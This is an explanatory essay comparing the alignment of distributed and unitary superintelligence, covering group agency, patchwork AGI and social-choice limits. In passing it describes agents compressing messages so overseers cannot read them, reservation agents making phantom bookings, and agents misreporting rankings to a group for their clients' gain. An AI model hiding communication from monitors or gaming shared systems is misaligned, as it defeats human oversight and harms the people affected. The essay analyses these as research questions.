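# Whether Distributed Superintelligence Is Easier or Harder to Align than a Single Agent

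## The two forms of superintelligence and the dispute over their safety

Superintelligence is a hypothetical level of machine intelligence far above that of people. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word for any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in nearly every domain. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the term for a system more capable than large organisations of humans. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to perform any task that people routinely perform, is less capable than superintelligence.

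An AI system is aligned to the extent that it pursues what the people it should serve want or would endorse. Whether a system is aligned depends on who those people are, so they need to be specified each time. For example, a trading program may do exactly what its owner wants while ruining the people on the other side of its trades.

Superintelligence might arrive as a unitary agent, with one set of goals and one place where it makes decisions, or as a distributed, or collective, superintelligence. A distributed superintelligence is a system of many members, none superintelligent alone, whose joint performance far exceeds that of any human or existing human organisation. The members could all be AI systems or include people. Writers on AI risk disagree about which form would be easier to align with human interests.

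### Bostrom's three forms and the singleton

Bostrom's book describes three ways an intellect could surpass ours. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, much as humans do work that other animals cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* uses the book's definition, which requires the whole to far outperform any current cognitive system across a wide range of general fields. By that definition, a large company or a scientific field is a collective intelligence but not a superintelligence.

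*Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on the relevant chapter, compares the collective route with the speed route. A collective needs a task that its members can split up and do in parallel. Communication among them adds overhead, and no single part of the collective runs as fast as a comparable speed-based system would. *Superintelligence 5* infers that a fast single mind could do anything a comparable collective could, at least as well. The fast mind could try different approaches one after another, so the varied knowledge and approaches that people bring to a group need not be an exception.

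The forms may not stay separate in the long run. Bostrom held that they differ in "direct reach", meaning the tasks each is good at from the start, but that each could eventually lead to the others. A distributed superintelligence that people had kept safe might therefore build a unitary one, which would raise the question of safety again. Bostrom also points out, in a passage reproduced on the site organism.earth, that the definition of collective intelligence does not imply that a society with more of it is better off, or even wiser.

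The term "singleton" describes a system's position in the world, whereas "unitary agent" describes its internal structure. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton, as could a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a moral code whose followers enforce it on one another everywhere. Bostrom wrote that "A singleton need not be monolithic" and could contain many different independent agents with their own goals. A million agents under one enforceable constitution would therefore be a singleton if they had no outside rival, while one superintelligent model with equally strong rivals would not.

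### From the noosphere to patchwork AGI

The idea of a distributed superintelligence is older than AI. In the first half of the twentieth century, the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin described a noosphere, a layer of thought that human minds would form around the Earth as they grew more closely connected. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen developed the idea in technical form as the global brain, in which the world's people, their computers and the links between them work as a nervous system for the planet.

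Heylighen also argued, in a 2012 paper, that superintelligence could hardly arise in any other way. He held that intelligence depends on a body, feedback from an environment and exchange with other agents, so a program confined to a computer would lack what it needs to improve itself explosively. He concluded that because intelligence has to be embedded in a network, the network is the natural place for superintelligence to arise. The premise is plausible, but it does not fully support the conclusion. A single agent with internet access is also embedded in a network, and it can draw on the knowledge and labour of millions of people while making every decision itself.

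The engineer Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services model (2019) instead consists of services, each a piece of software that does one bounded job, such as translating a text or designing a component. According to *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), the model holds that superintelligent capabilities are more likely to come from the coordination of many such services than from one monolithic agent. Much of the model's appeal for safety comes from the services' bounded jobs, because a translation service, for example, does not need long-term plans.

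Tomašev and four co-authors at Google DeepMind set out the current form of the distributed picture in December 2025. Their patchwork AGI hypothesis holds that general intelligence may first appear in a network of AI agents that each lack it. An agent here is an AI system that uses tools such as web search to pursue a goal. In the paper's example, four agents produce a financial analysis that none of them could produce alone. Agent A receives the assignment and hands the search for market news and company filings to Agent B. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, computes the trends. Agent A then writes up the results.

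The example is already dated, because a single leading model of late 2026 can do all four jobs, but the economic part of the argument does not depend on it. Tomašev and colleagues reason that a frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will keep buying cheaper specialists, and systems will develop to route work among them. Shared protocols that let agents find and call on one another make the routing cheaper. The transition to AGI could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduced a better way of distributing the work. Either way, people might fail to recognise it, because no individual product would have crossed a threshold. The paper suggests watching for networks that routinely solve problems beyond any of their members, over a wide enough range of fields.

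### How many decide, who takes part, and who is in charge

The word "distributed" covers at least three properties of a system: how many decision-makers it has, how much people take part in it, and whether anyone has authority over the whole. Both supporters and critics of distributed superintelligence tend to treat these as one property, but the three vary independently, as four cases show.

| Case | Decision-makers | Part played by people | Authority over the whole |
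|---|---|---|---|
| A single model | One | They train and instruct it | Its developer |
| One firm's agent team | Many, often copies of one model | A few staff set the task and check the result | The firm |
| An open market of agents | Many, with different owners | Owners set aims and budgets | Nobody, apart from regulators with partial powers |
| A human-AI network | Many, some of them human | They do some of the work and make some of the decisions | Varies: a hospital has a management, an online community may not |

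An agent team is easy to misclassify. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents at the AI company Anthropic working on one mathematical proof under layered safety controls. Despite the number of agents, one company owns them all and can halt the run. If the same agents were divided among 1,000 competing owners, the software would be identical, but nobody could order all of them to stop.

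The role of people in a network also needs to be specified, because they can work in it without having any say in its goals. Tomašev and colleagues consider a collective of AI agents that hires people for narrow expert tasks or physical work, while the agents alone set the objectives. They still count this as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense. Counting the people and machines in such a network wouldn't reveal that only the machines choose its goals.

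Even the first row of the table is a simplification. A developer usually runs many instances of a model at once, each with its own task and information. Counting them as one decision-maker is fair only as long as they pursue the same goals.

### The opposed positions and the meanings of "easier"

The case for dispersal is that it limits the damage when something goes wrong. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". In a divided world, a state that adopts a ruinous economic system may lose ground to its competitors. Other states may intervene, some of its people may leave, and its reformers have better examples to point to. A bad singleton has none of these protections. The same argument applied to AI is that a fault in one system among many leaves the rest intact and gives people time to react. This assumes that the other systems do not share the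 fault and that the faulty one cannot overpower them.

The case for a single agent is that people could examine it before release. Tomašev and colleagues observe that if AGI first emerged as one system at one institution, its developers could in principle measure its abilities, characterise its alignment and add safeguards before releasing it. With a patchwork of agents, the task becomes "more akin to system governance than single-agent value alignment", and they warn that collective behaviour may not be predictable from the properties of individual agents. They propose governing the patchwork through market rules, monitoring and regulation, and do not recommend building a single agent instead. Tom Davenport, co-author of a book on AI agents, goes further in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026). He thinks that people can supervise perhaps ten agents at most, that "the potential for mischief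 seems to rise" with their number, and that the law should ban large swarms.

Bostrom also argued for unity in the same essay that warned against it. Arms races, a scramble to colonise space and harmful evolutionary trends are coordination problems that a world with many independent powers at the top may be unable to solve, but that a good singleton could. The argument therefore depends largely on how likely a singleton is to be good, which is again the alignment problem.

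These arguments often miss each other because "easier to align" has several meanings. It can mean a lower chance of catastrophe, or a better expected outcome, and the two can point in opposite directions. Suppose that a unitary system has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, with a value of 0, and otherwise gives people everything they could reasonably want, with a value of 1. Suppose that a distributed system has only a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, but that rivalry among its members holds the outcome to 0.7 the rest of the time. The expected values are

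- unitary: 0.90 × 1 = 0.90
- distributed: 0.98 × 0.7 ≈ 0.69

The distributed system is one-fifth as likely as the single agent to end in disaster, but its average outcome is still worse. To match the single agent's average, it would have to score about 0.92 whenever it avoided catastrophe. Someone who cares most about survival will still choose the distributed system.

"Easier" can also mean that finding and removing a fault takes less money, time and lost service. A developer can replace a faulty model everywhere at once, if the model does not resist. In a market, somebody has to persuade or compel thousands of owners to act, although one bad agent can be removed while the others keep running. Correction also changes the calculation above, because people who can still repair a system are not stuck with an outcome of 0.7.

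In each of these senses, a fair comparison has to hold capability fixed, since a network of agents that can do very little is safe because of its weakness rather than its structure.

### Do more agents add more capability?

Genewein and colleagues list large multi-agent collectives as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. They estimate that effective computing power, which combines better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms, has been growing about tenfold a year. If that growth lasted another decade, developers could run more AI instances than there are people on Earth for every one they can run today.

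The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that such numbers would help much. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argued in October that more agents bring speed because they can work through many problems at once. They bring much less of the intelligence needed for harder problems, where the gains "often diminish incredibly quickly and may even saturate". Naam finds it hard to see even billions of copies of today's models making repeated breakthroughs on the hardest questions. He concedes that the experimental data are thin and that better ways of dividing up problems would change his assessment.

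Others have found similar limits. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* compared 180 agent configurations in a controlled study and found that adding agents often stopped improving performance, and sometimes made it worse when the arrangement did not suit the task. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues on theoretical grounds that a growing supply of research effort speeds up progress only as fast as people learn to use more of it at once.

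Mathematical results from 2026 support the opposite view, though they are not clean tests. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that in September the company's Claude model, using dozens of agents, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. In November a newer model did it in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and Martin puts the number of agents at 1,000. That is about nine times faster, but the model had changed along with the number of agents, and Naam would expect speed on a theorem that had already been proved.

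The Navier–Stokes problem is harder for Naam to account for, because it had been open for roughly 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, with a computer-checkable version, that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), the swarm had 10,000 members and needed 88 hours, or about a century of agent time. So a large swarm can reach a result at the frontier. We cannot tell from the result alone how much of the credit belongs to the swarm and how much to the internal model that its members ran on.

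Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a better-controlled comparison in software security. A swarm of 45 agents that shared a forum searched 15 open-source projects for vulnerabilities and found 266, using 27 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Agents working separately on assigned parts of the code found 21, using 6.5 million. About half of the swarm's finds lay outside the directories assigned to the separate agents, and within those directories the two methods used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability, so the swarm's advantage came largely from choosing where to look. Only 12 vulnerabilities turned up in both searches.

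Bug-hunting splits easily into independent pieces. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* argues that most economically relevant tasks can be split among agents, and if so, Naam's ceiling would matter less for the economy than for basic research. Groups have more trouble with decisions that depend on pooling what different members know. In a second experiment, Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as which candidate to hire, and divided the facts among them so that the shared evidence favoured the wrong one. A single agent holding all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running the strongest model, Mythos 5, did so about 85 per cent of the time, and groups running the other models between 17 and 36 per cent.

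## When a group counts as one agent

To ask whether one agent is easier to align than many, we need a way to tell one from many, which is difficult with organised groups. A company can pursue a strategy for longer than any of its employees stay, and people routinely speak of what a state wants or what a firm believes. If a network of AI systems can have goals in the same sense, people have to align the network as well as its members.

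### Three conditions and four cases

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set out an influential account of such groups in their book *Group Agency* (2011). They call a collective that is itself an agent a group agent. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions that anything must meet to be an agent, whether it is a person, an animal, a robot or an organisation:

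- Representation: it has internal states that stand for how things are.
- Goals: it has internal states that stand for how it would like things to be.
- Capacity to act: it can affect its environment in pursuit of its goals, guided by its representations.

A person meets all three conditions if they believe there is tea in the kitchen, want some and go to get it. The conditions don't include being conscious or having a body, so an organisation could meet them too.

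The pedestrians on a street each have beliefs and goals, but List finds no explanatory benefit in treating the crowd as a single agent. Workers on strike are a closer case because they act together and may share an intention, but List still attributes the agency to the individual workers. To be an agent, a collective needs an organisation that forms views and goals for the whole.

A firm can count as one agent because its accounts and forecasts represent its situation, its board sets targets, and its staff act on both. Its members may disagree or even fight over its direction, but in List's view the firm remains an agent as long as we need to treat it as one to explain what it does. List adds that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' model of a rational, self-interested agent better than any human does.

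Markets are harder to classify. Prices reflect scarcity, and trading changes the world, so a market arguably represents the world and can act on it. But buyers want low prices, sellers want high ones, and nobody sets a goal for the whole, so an ordinary market seems to lack a goal of its own. The philosopher Nicholas Shea defends a related requirement for AI systems. He argues that anyone who explains a system's agency by its real internal representations should also require some unity of purpose.

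*Aligning AI Teams* (2026) describes the kind of AI team that developers now run, in which several instances of one model work at the same time towards one goal, each with its own role, tools and starting task. An instance becomes active when a task or message arrives in its queue, and it can send messages that activate others. Such a team clearly has a goal and can act, but whether it represents its situation as a group depends on how the instances share what they learn. The team has a picture of the situation beyond the instances' separate ones if they maintain a common record, correct it and act on it, but not if each keeps its findings to itself. By this standard, the 45 bug-hunting agents that shared a forum came closer to being a group agent than the agents that searched their own directories alone.

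In October 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents had hacked companies, the Google DeepMind researcher Matija Franklin asked List whether such systems showed early signs of group agency. List called the developments scary for society and fascinating to study (Franklin and Rachman 2026, *Q&A*). He then discussed how groups pool judgments, describing a 1990s study in which the political scientist Nicholas Miller took a class's multiple-choice exams and added an imaginary student who always gave the class's most common answer. This student did far better than the average real one. Condorcet's jury theorem explains this result. If each voter is right more often than not, and their errors are independent, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. With 101 voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time.

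However, Miller's invented student has no goals and only answers questions. A swarm could outperform its members in the same way without being an agent, so great collective ability is not by itself evidence of group agency. List does see a strong parallel between AI and organisations. In the same interview, he described group agents such as the Roman Catholic Church as arguably the first artificial agents. He suggested that the long debate about how to treat such groups, including when no particular person is to blame for a harm, offers a template for AI.

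### The discursive dilemma

A group agent needs views that it can act on, and the obvious way to get them is to let the members vote. This can fail even if every member reasons perfectly. Suppose that three AI agents review a software update and have to report jointly on three claims:

- P: the update changes the payment system.
- If P then Q: if the update changes the payment system, a person must approve it.
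- Q: a person must approve the update.

| | P | If P then Q | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent. Agent 1 accepts both premises and the conclusion. Agent 2 thinks that the update changes the payment system but that this doesn't require approval. Agent 3 thinks that changing the payment system would require approval but that this update doesn't change it. By majority, however, the group accepts P and "if P then Q" but rejects Q, which follows from them.

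Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* introduces this problem, the discursive dilemma, through a case from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the appellant was forced to confess. One judge finds only that the evidence was inadmissible, another finds only that the confession was forced, and the third finds neither. Two of the three therefore favour a retrial, although a majority rejects each ground for it.

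A group that has to act cannot leave the contradiction in place, because the three agents will either send the update to a person or not. They could vote on the premises and derive the conclusion, in which case the group would ask for approval although two of its three members think this unnecessary. Or they could vote on the conclusion and give up a premise that most members accept. Either way, the group takes a position that most of its members reject. It could avoid this by copying one member on every question, but then the other two would have no influence. It could also adopt only what all three members accept, but then it would have no view on any of the three claims.

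List cites mathematical results showing that this problem is general. A rational group's view on a claim is not generally determined by its members' views on that claim alone, whether by majority or another rule. Members' views on all the connected claims, taken together, determine what the group thinks about each one.

In extreme cases, the group holds a view that no member shares. Suppose a group releases a product only if it has passed three safety tests. Each of three agents believes a different test failed, so all three oppose the release. For each test, however, two of the three believe the product passed. If the group takes a majority vote on each test and bases its decision on those votes, it concludes that the product passed all three and releases it.

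To have something like a mind of its own, a group has to keep track of its conclusions, notice when they clash, and act on the corrected set, even when this goes against its members' opinions. Anyone who wants to predict the group's next decision therefore needs to know its procedure and earlier commitments. Asking the members of an AI network what they favour could give a wrong forecast of what the network will do.

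### Is group agency only a way of speaking?

The philosopher Manuel Velasquez thinks that talk of group minds is at best an analogy. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) recounts his argument that actions always originate in a corporation's members, and that the corporation only shapes their intentions and carries them out. In his view, people have conscious minds that literally contain beliefs and intentions, while a group has intentions only in an "as-if" sense, because we find the comparison useful or because the law requires us to treat it that way. The philosopher Peter French had taken the opposite view in 1979, arguing that a corporation's organisational chart and decision rules combine individual acts into a decision that belongs to the corporation.

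List argues that we have provisional grounds to believe in group agents because we cannot make sense of how firms and states behave without treating them as agents. Economists already model firms as rational agents, and scholars of international relations do the same with states. We believe in gravity by the same standard, because our best physics cannot do without it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had proposed that anything is an agent if we can usefully and extensively predict its behaviour by treating it as one. For List, something is an agent if it meets the three conditions, and successful prediction is evidence that it does.

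Velasquez's objection is weaker for AI networks than for companies, because it relies on the members having conscious minds and the group lacking one. In a network made up only of AI systems, the members may not be conscious either. The objection would then count just as much against calling a single AI model an agent. People would also still need to predict what the network will do.

The word "indispensable" is a weaker point in List's argument. Someone who knew every vote and every rule could work out a group's decision without mentioning the group's beliefs. But someone who could track every neuron might do the same for a person, and we don't conclude that people lack beliefs. It is more useful to ask how well the simpler description, in terms of beliefs, predicts what a group will do, particularly when circumstances change.

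### A test by intervention

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a mathematical criterion for when a group counts as one agent. The criterion compares a detailed model of the group with a simpler model that replaces the group with a single decision-maker.

1. Build the detailed model. It contains the members' decisions, chance events and outcomes, with arrows for what affects what. Each variable also has a rule that governs it. For a decision, the rule is the member's strategy.
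2. Define an agent. A decision-maker is an agent with utility function U if, for every setting c of the other rules, its strategy s gives the highest available expected utility, E[U | s, c]. This is too easy to satisfy if U is constant, because every strategy is then equally good. A non-trivial agent must also behave differently under at least two settings of the other rules.
3. Build the simpler model and two translations. One translation, τ, turns detailed outcomes V into simple outcomes V\*. The other, ω, turns a change that someone could make to the detailed system into a change to the simple one.
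4. Compare the two. For every change y that ω covers, the models must give the same probabilities: Pr(τ(V) after y) = Pr(V\* after ω(y)).

If the models match, and the decision-maker in the simple one meets the definition of an agent, the group counts as a collective agent.

The simplest example in Jørgensen and colleagues' paper is an actor-critic system, a common design in machine learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action that the critic scores highest. The critic aims for accurate predictions and the actor for high scores, so neither maximises reward itself. Suppose that action A brings a reward 30 per cent of the time and action B 80 per cent. The critic learns these figures, so the actor chooses B. If an engineer swaps the odds, the critic's scores swap and the actor chooses A. A single agent that maximised reward would make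 the same choices, and the paper proves that the one-agent model matches the more detailed model of the actor and critic. This matters for safety because a standard method for finding incentives, applied to the parts, suggests that neither has an incentive to manipulate the state of the world, but the system as a whole does have one because the state determines the reward.

They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country set its pollution level by a vote. They changed how much individual citizens gained from pollution, then tested whether a model with one agent per country could predict the results better than a baseline forecast that ignored the changes. Under median voting, which adopts the middle preference, the one-agent model cut the prediction error by 89 per cent. Under a rule that picks the level with the greatest total benefit and uses payments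 to keep citizens honest, it cut the error by 95 per cent, although the researchers already knew from the mathematics that the model would fit that case. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the model did 9 per cent worse than the baseline. The voting rule affected how well a single agent could represent each country, even though the citizens were the same. The poor result for random choice is less conclusive than the good ones, because the researchers might have missed a way of translating the citizens into a single agent that would have worked.

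Agents that share a goal can still fail the test. Suppose that two agents each choose between an old and a new file format. Both get a payoff of 1 if they both use the old format, 2 if they both use the new one, and 0 if they differ. If both use the old format, neither gains by switching alone, so they can get stuck there. A single agent making both choices would always pick the new format. The one-agent model therefore predicts only the new format, but the pair can settle on either, so the pair fails the test. The pair would pass if each agent instead chose on the assumption that the other would adapt. Copies of one AI system might reason about each other in a similar way, but Jørgensen and colleagues leave that question for later work.

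They also prove that, under two conditions, a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if each member follows a strategy that stays the same however the rest of the system works. The conditions are that the simple model keeps all the information on which the group acts, and that every change to the simple model corresponds to some change in the detailed one. Designers could in principle use this result to keep a network from becoming an agent, but capable AI agents are useful largely because they adapt.

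The criterion applies only to systems that have settled into a stable pattern, not to agents that are still learning or whose strategies keep cycling. The definition also puts few restrictions on which variables and translations the researcher chooses. The main limit is that the test needs a causal model of the network and knowledge of how it would respond to changes. That is feasible for a simulated vote, but much harder for thousands of language-model agents with different owners. Jørgensen and colleagues have not yet developed a full theory of when collective agents will emerge.

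### Copies, parts and the boundary between one and many

A single agent is also hard to define. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described the human mind as a society of many small processes, none of which is intelligent alone. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that if such parts can themselves be agents, no level of description is privileged for identifying agents. A neighbour could correctly describe a person as one agent while a neuroscientist correctly describes the same person as many.

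AI models raise the problem in a new form because a developer can run thousands of instances with the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. In *AGIs as collectives*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020) expected that even a developer that trained a single AGI would want to copy it many times and let the copies share what they learned. He called the result a collective AGI. Unlike Drexler's specialised services, each member is generally intelligent and could have large-scale goals of its own. The members also differ from the modules of a single AGI, which are trained together for one objective.

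Ngo compares a collective AGI with a single AGI that can do the same intellectual work, and finds four differences that could matter for safety:

- Interpretability: the members need a common language, which people might be able to read, especially if they limit how much the members can send. The modules of a single AGI may communicate in ways that nobody else understands.
- Flexibility: a collective can redesign its own procedures more easily than a single AGI can rearrange its modules.
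- Retraining: a developer can train a single AGI on a new objective. In a collective whose members learned separately, it is hard to tell which of them deserve credit for a joint result. An agent that tries a new skill may disrupt the others, and the lower reward then teaches it to stop.
- Agency: members with different goals may pull in different directions, which would make the whole less goal-directed. But competition among them could also push the whole towards dangerous behaviour.

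Ngo concludes that the danger depends mainly on how the members are trained, and that if the training is the same, it is much less clear whether a group or a single agent is preferable. The point about retraining is weaker for today's teams of identical instances, which a developer can replace all at once. Donald Hobson, a commenter on the essay, objected to the hope for interpretability. He argued that agents with a narrow channel would compress their messages, and that a perfectly compressed message looks like noise to anyone who doesn't know how to decompress it.

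Hobson also doubted that the line between one AI and several "carves reality at the joints", and listed nine degrees of sameness, from two systems that are identical bit for bit, through systems that share a network but no memories, to systems with different designs and training. Hobson suggested two ways to make the distinction clearer. We could count systems as separate agents if their ultimate goals differ enough for them to act strategically against each other. Or we could imagine cutting every cable between two sets of computers, and count two agents if both sides kept pursuing goals.

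These tests give different answers for copies. Two instances that bargain for a buyer and a seller may act strategically against each other, despite their identical weights. Instances that work on the same proof share a goal, so they look like one agent by the test of goals. They look like two by the other test, because each half could continue the proof if someone cut the cables between them. An actor and its critic look like one by that test, because the actor would have no scores by which to choose if it were cut off. The right count depends on its purpose. Someone correcting a fault in the weights can treat identical copies as one, because they all share the fault. Predicting a negotiation requires counting the goals, and predicting what a team will do requires knowing how well its members coordinate, which identical weights do not guarantee.

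Wei Dai, another researcher who commented on the essay, asked whether "safer" meant less likely to cause an immediate catastrophe or more likely to lead to a good long-term outcome. Ngo replied that the main arguments for danger from AGI rely on properties such as agency and unbounded goals, so a system with less of them should be safer, other things being equal. Dai disagreed, arguing that there are many separate arguments for danger, that most types of AGI are probably unsafe, and that the few safe designs may well be strongly agentic. In Dai's view, a system is therefore not safer just because it is less of an agent. Dai also worried that humanity might survive but good values would control only a small part of the future.

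Ngo answered that most of these other arguments had received too little scrutiny to deserve much confidence, and that people who predict disaster carry the burden of proof. Dai did not think it bold to claim that superhuman AI would be unusually dangerous, since it would be more powerful than anything before it, and civilisation's ability to damage itself had grown with its power. Ngo's demand for scrutiny is reasonable, but Dai's objection still rules out a quick argument for distributed systems. A market that fails every test of group agency may still ruin the people who depend on it, and a well-organised group agent with good goals might protect them.

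## What it would mean for a collective to be aligned

Suppose a flood cuts the power to two hospitals, and each sends an AI agent to bid for the only spare generator in the region. North Hospital has ten patients on life support and can pay up to £200,000. South Hospital has two and can pay up to £300,000. Both agents bid honestly, obey the law and stay within their hospitals' limits. South wins at just over £200,000, and North's ten patients die. If North had won, South's two patients would have died instead.

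Whether these agents form an aligned collective depends on which of three things we mean:

- Member alignment: each member pursues what its own user wants.
- Group-agent alignment: the collective is an agent in its own right, and its goals are ones that the people it should serve want or would endorse.
- Outcome alignment: the members' interaction has results that those people want or would endorse, whether or not the collective has goals.

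The auction has member alignment because each agent bids as faithfully as it can for its hospital. It lacks outcome alignment if it should serve all twelve patients. Group-agent alignment doesn't apply, because two rival bidders have no common goal and so don't meet the conditions for group agency. A failure of member alignment can also improve the outcome. If South's agent had found out about North's patients and quietly stopped bidding, fewer people would have died, but the agent would have betrayed its hospital.

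A collective's group-agent alignment can also differ from its alignment in the other two senses. Jørgensen and colleagues warn that simple AI systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" whose goals differ from those of every member. A group agent with good goals can also do harm through ignorance. For example, a relief network that wants to feed a district might send so much free grain that it bankrupts the farmers who would have fed the district the following year.

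South's patients at least gain from the auction. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which almost everybody loses. Three rival AI reservation systems in San Francisco learn to make phantom bookings to secure tables for their own users. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms raise prices to match the apparent demand. By the end of the evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people cannot get a meal, although every system did what it was built to do.

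Aligning each member therefore does not guarantee that the collective is aligned. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) similarly concluded from experiments on teams that "alignment does not compose by default".

Some researchers use "collective misalignment" in a way that fits none of the three senses. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) studies populations of agents that all run on the same model and choose between two opinions. A population that starts evenly split may settle on the opinion that the model favours. But if enough agents start with the other opinion, conformity can lead the whole population to adopt it, and the paper counts this as collective misalignment. Researchers can measure this without deciding whether the population has goals. However, the baseline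 is the model's own leaning rather than anybody's interests, so if a model leaned towards a harmful opinion, a population that adopted the harmless one through conformity would count as misaligned.

### Aligned to whom?

Each bidder at the auction has an obvious user, but the auction as a whole has none. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that this difficulty is present in every case of alignment. LaCroix borrows the economists' term "principal" for a person who delegates a task, and extends it to anyone whom the system affects. Alignment can then fail in three ways:

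- Objectives: the system pursues a poor stand-in for what the principal wants. For example, a policing model that should reduce crime learns from arrest records, which largely reflect where the police have already been.
- Information: the principal cannot tell what the system is doing, or whether it has done the job.
- Principals: the system serves some people at the expense of others.

LaCroix concludes that we should ask whether a complex system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to align it, since it makes no sense to ask simply whether the system is aligned.

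*The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which agents for four principals, a charity, two governments and a logistics company, have to deliver medical aid together after an earthquake. All four principals want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens to come first, and the company wants to keep costs down. The paper calls an agent "holistically" aligned if its objectives fit with those of the other agents, it respects users' differing values, and it ensures humanity's well-being.

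They acknowledge that there may be no plan that satisfies all of this. They suggest choosing among the Pareto-optimal plans, which can't be improved for one party without making another worse off. This would rule out an evening of phantom bookings if a fairer system could seat more diners at no one's expense. It wouldn't settle who should get the generator, because giving it to either North or South is Pareto-optimal.

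LaCroix also proposes that alignment gets harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect a wider variety of people. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was comparatively easy to align because it has one precise task and few people have a direct stake in how it does it. A network of narrow specialists therefore seems to have an advantage over one general agent in member alignment. Outcome alignment is no easier on this account, because a network of a million specialists that runs much of an economy is as general as a single agent doing the same work and affects as many people.

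### Arrow's theorem and what it leaves open

A vote among the principals might settle the matter. Suppose three towns share a network of agents that controls a reservoir, and the network needs a single ranking of three uses for spare water.

| Town | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | Farms | Homes | River |
| Burford | Homes | River | Farms |
| Corley | River | Farms | Homes |

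Ashby and Corley prefer farms to homes, Ashby and Burford prefer homes to the river, and Burford and Corley prefer the river to farms. Each preference has a two-to-one majority, so the majority's preferences run in a circle. Whatever the network does with the water, two of the three towns would rather it did something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is not confined to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that we might want any method of combining rankings to meet:

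- Unrestricted domain: it works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: it always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- Weak Pareto: if everybody strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no individual whose strict preferences the group always shares.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x against y.

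Arrow's theorem shows that when there are more than two options, no rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all five conditions. This defeats one simple picture of collective alignment, in which a network first works out what "the people" prefer and then pursues it.

The theorem doesn't show that every group decision is arbitrary or unfair. With only two options, majority voting meets all the conditions. It also avoids circles if the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. This may happen when towns vote on how much water to release. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow’s Theorem*, observes that no arrangement of the options makes rankings like those in the table fit this pattern.

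Another way out is to use more than rankings. Arrow's method uses the order of each person's preferences but not their strength, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. But some comparisons don't require that. Ten deaths are worse than two, and a rule for the generator can take this into account without measuring anyone's state of mind.

A group can also give up one of the conditions, but this can give an agent devoted to its client a reason to lie to the group. Under the Borda count with three options, an option gets two points for each first place and one for each second place. Suppose that three agents rank A above B above C, and two rank B above C above A. B wins with 7 points to A's 6. If the last two agents instead rank B above A above C, A wins with 8 points to B's 7, even though no agent has changed its ranking of A relative to B. So if the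 two agents' clients prefer B to A and A to C, the agents do better for them by ranking C above A.

*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) proposes negotiation instead. In simulated cases, agents with different ethical outlooks debated how to share scarce medical resources among eight patients. Each objected to the other's plan, one because it deprived patients of nursing care and the other because it denied them intensive care. They ended with allocations that neither would have proposed alone. The paper describes this as sidestepping Arrow's theorem, which is accurate, but negotiation doesn't do what Arrow proved impossible. The theorem concerns a rule for producing rankings from every possible set of preferences, whereas a negotiated plan for eight patients is one decision.

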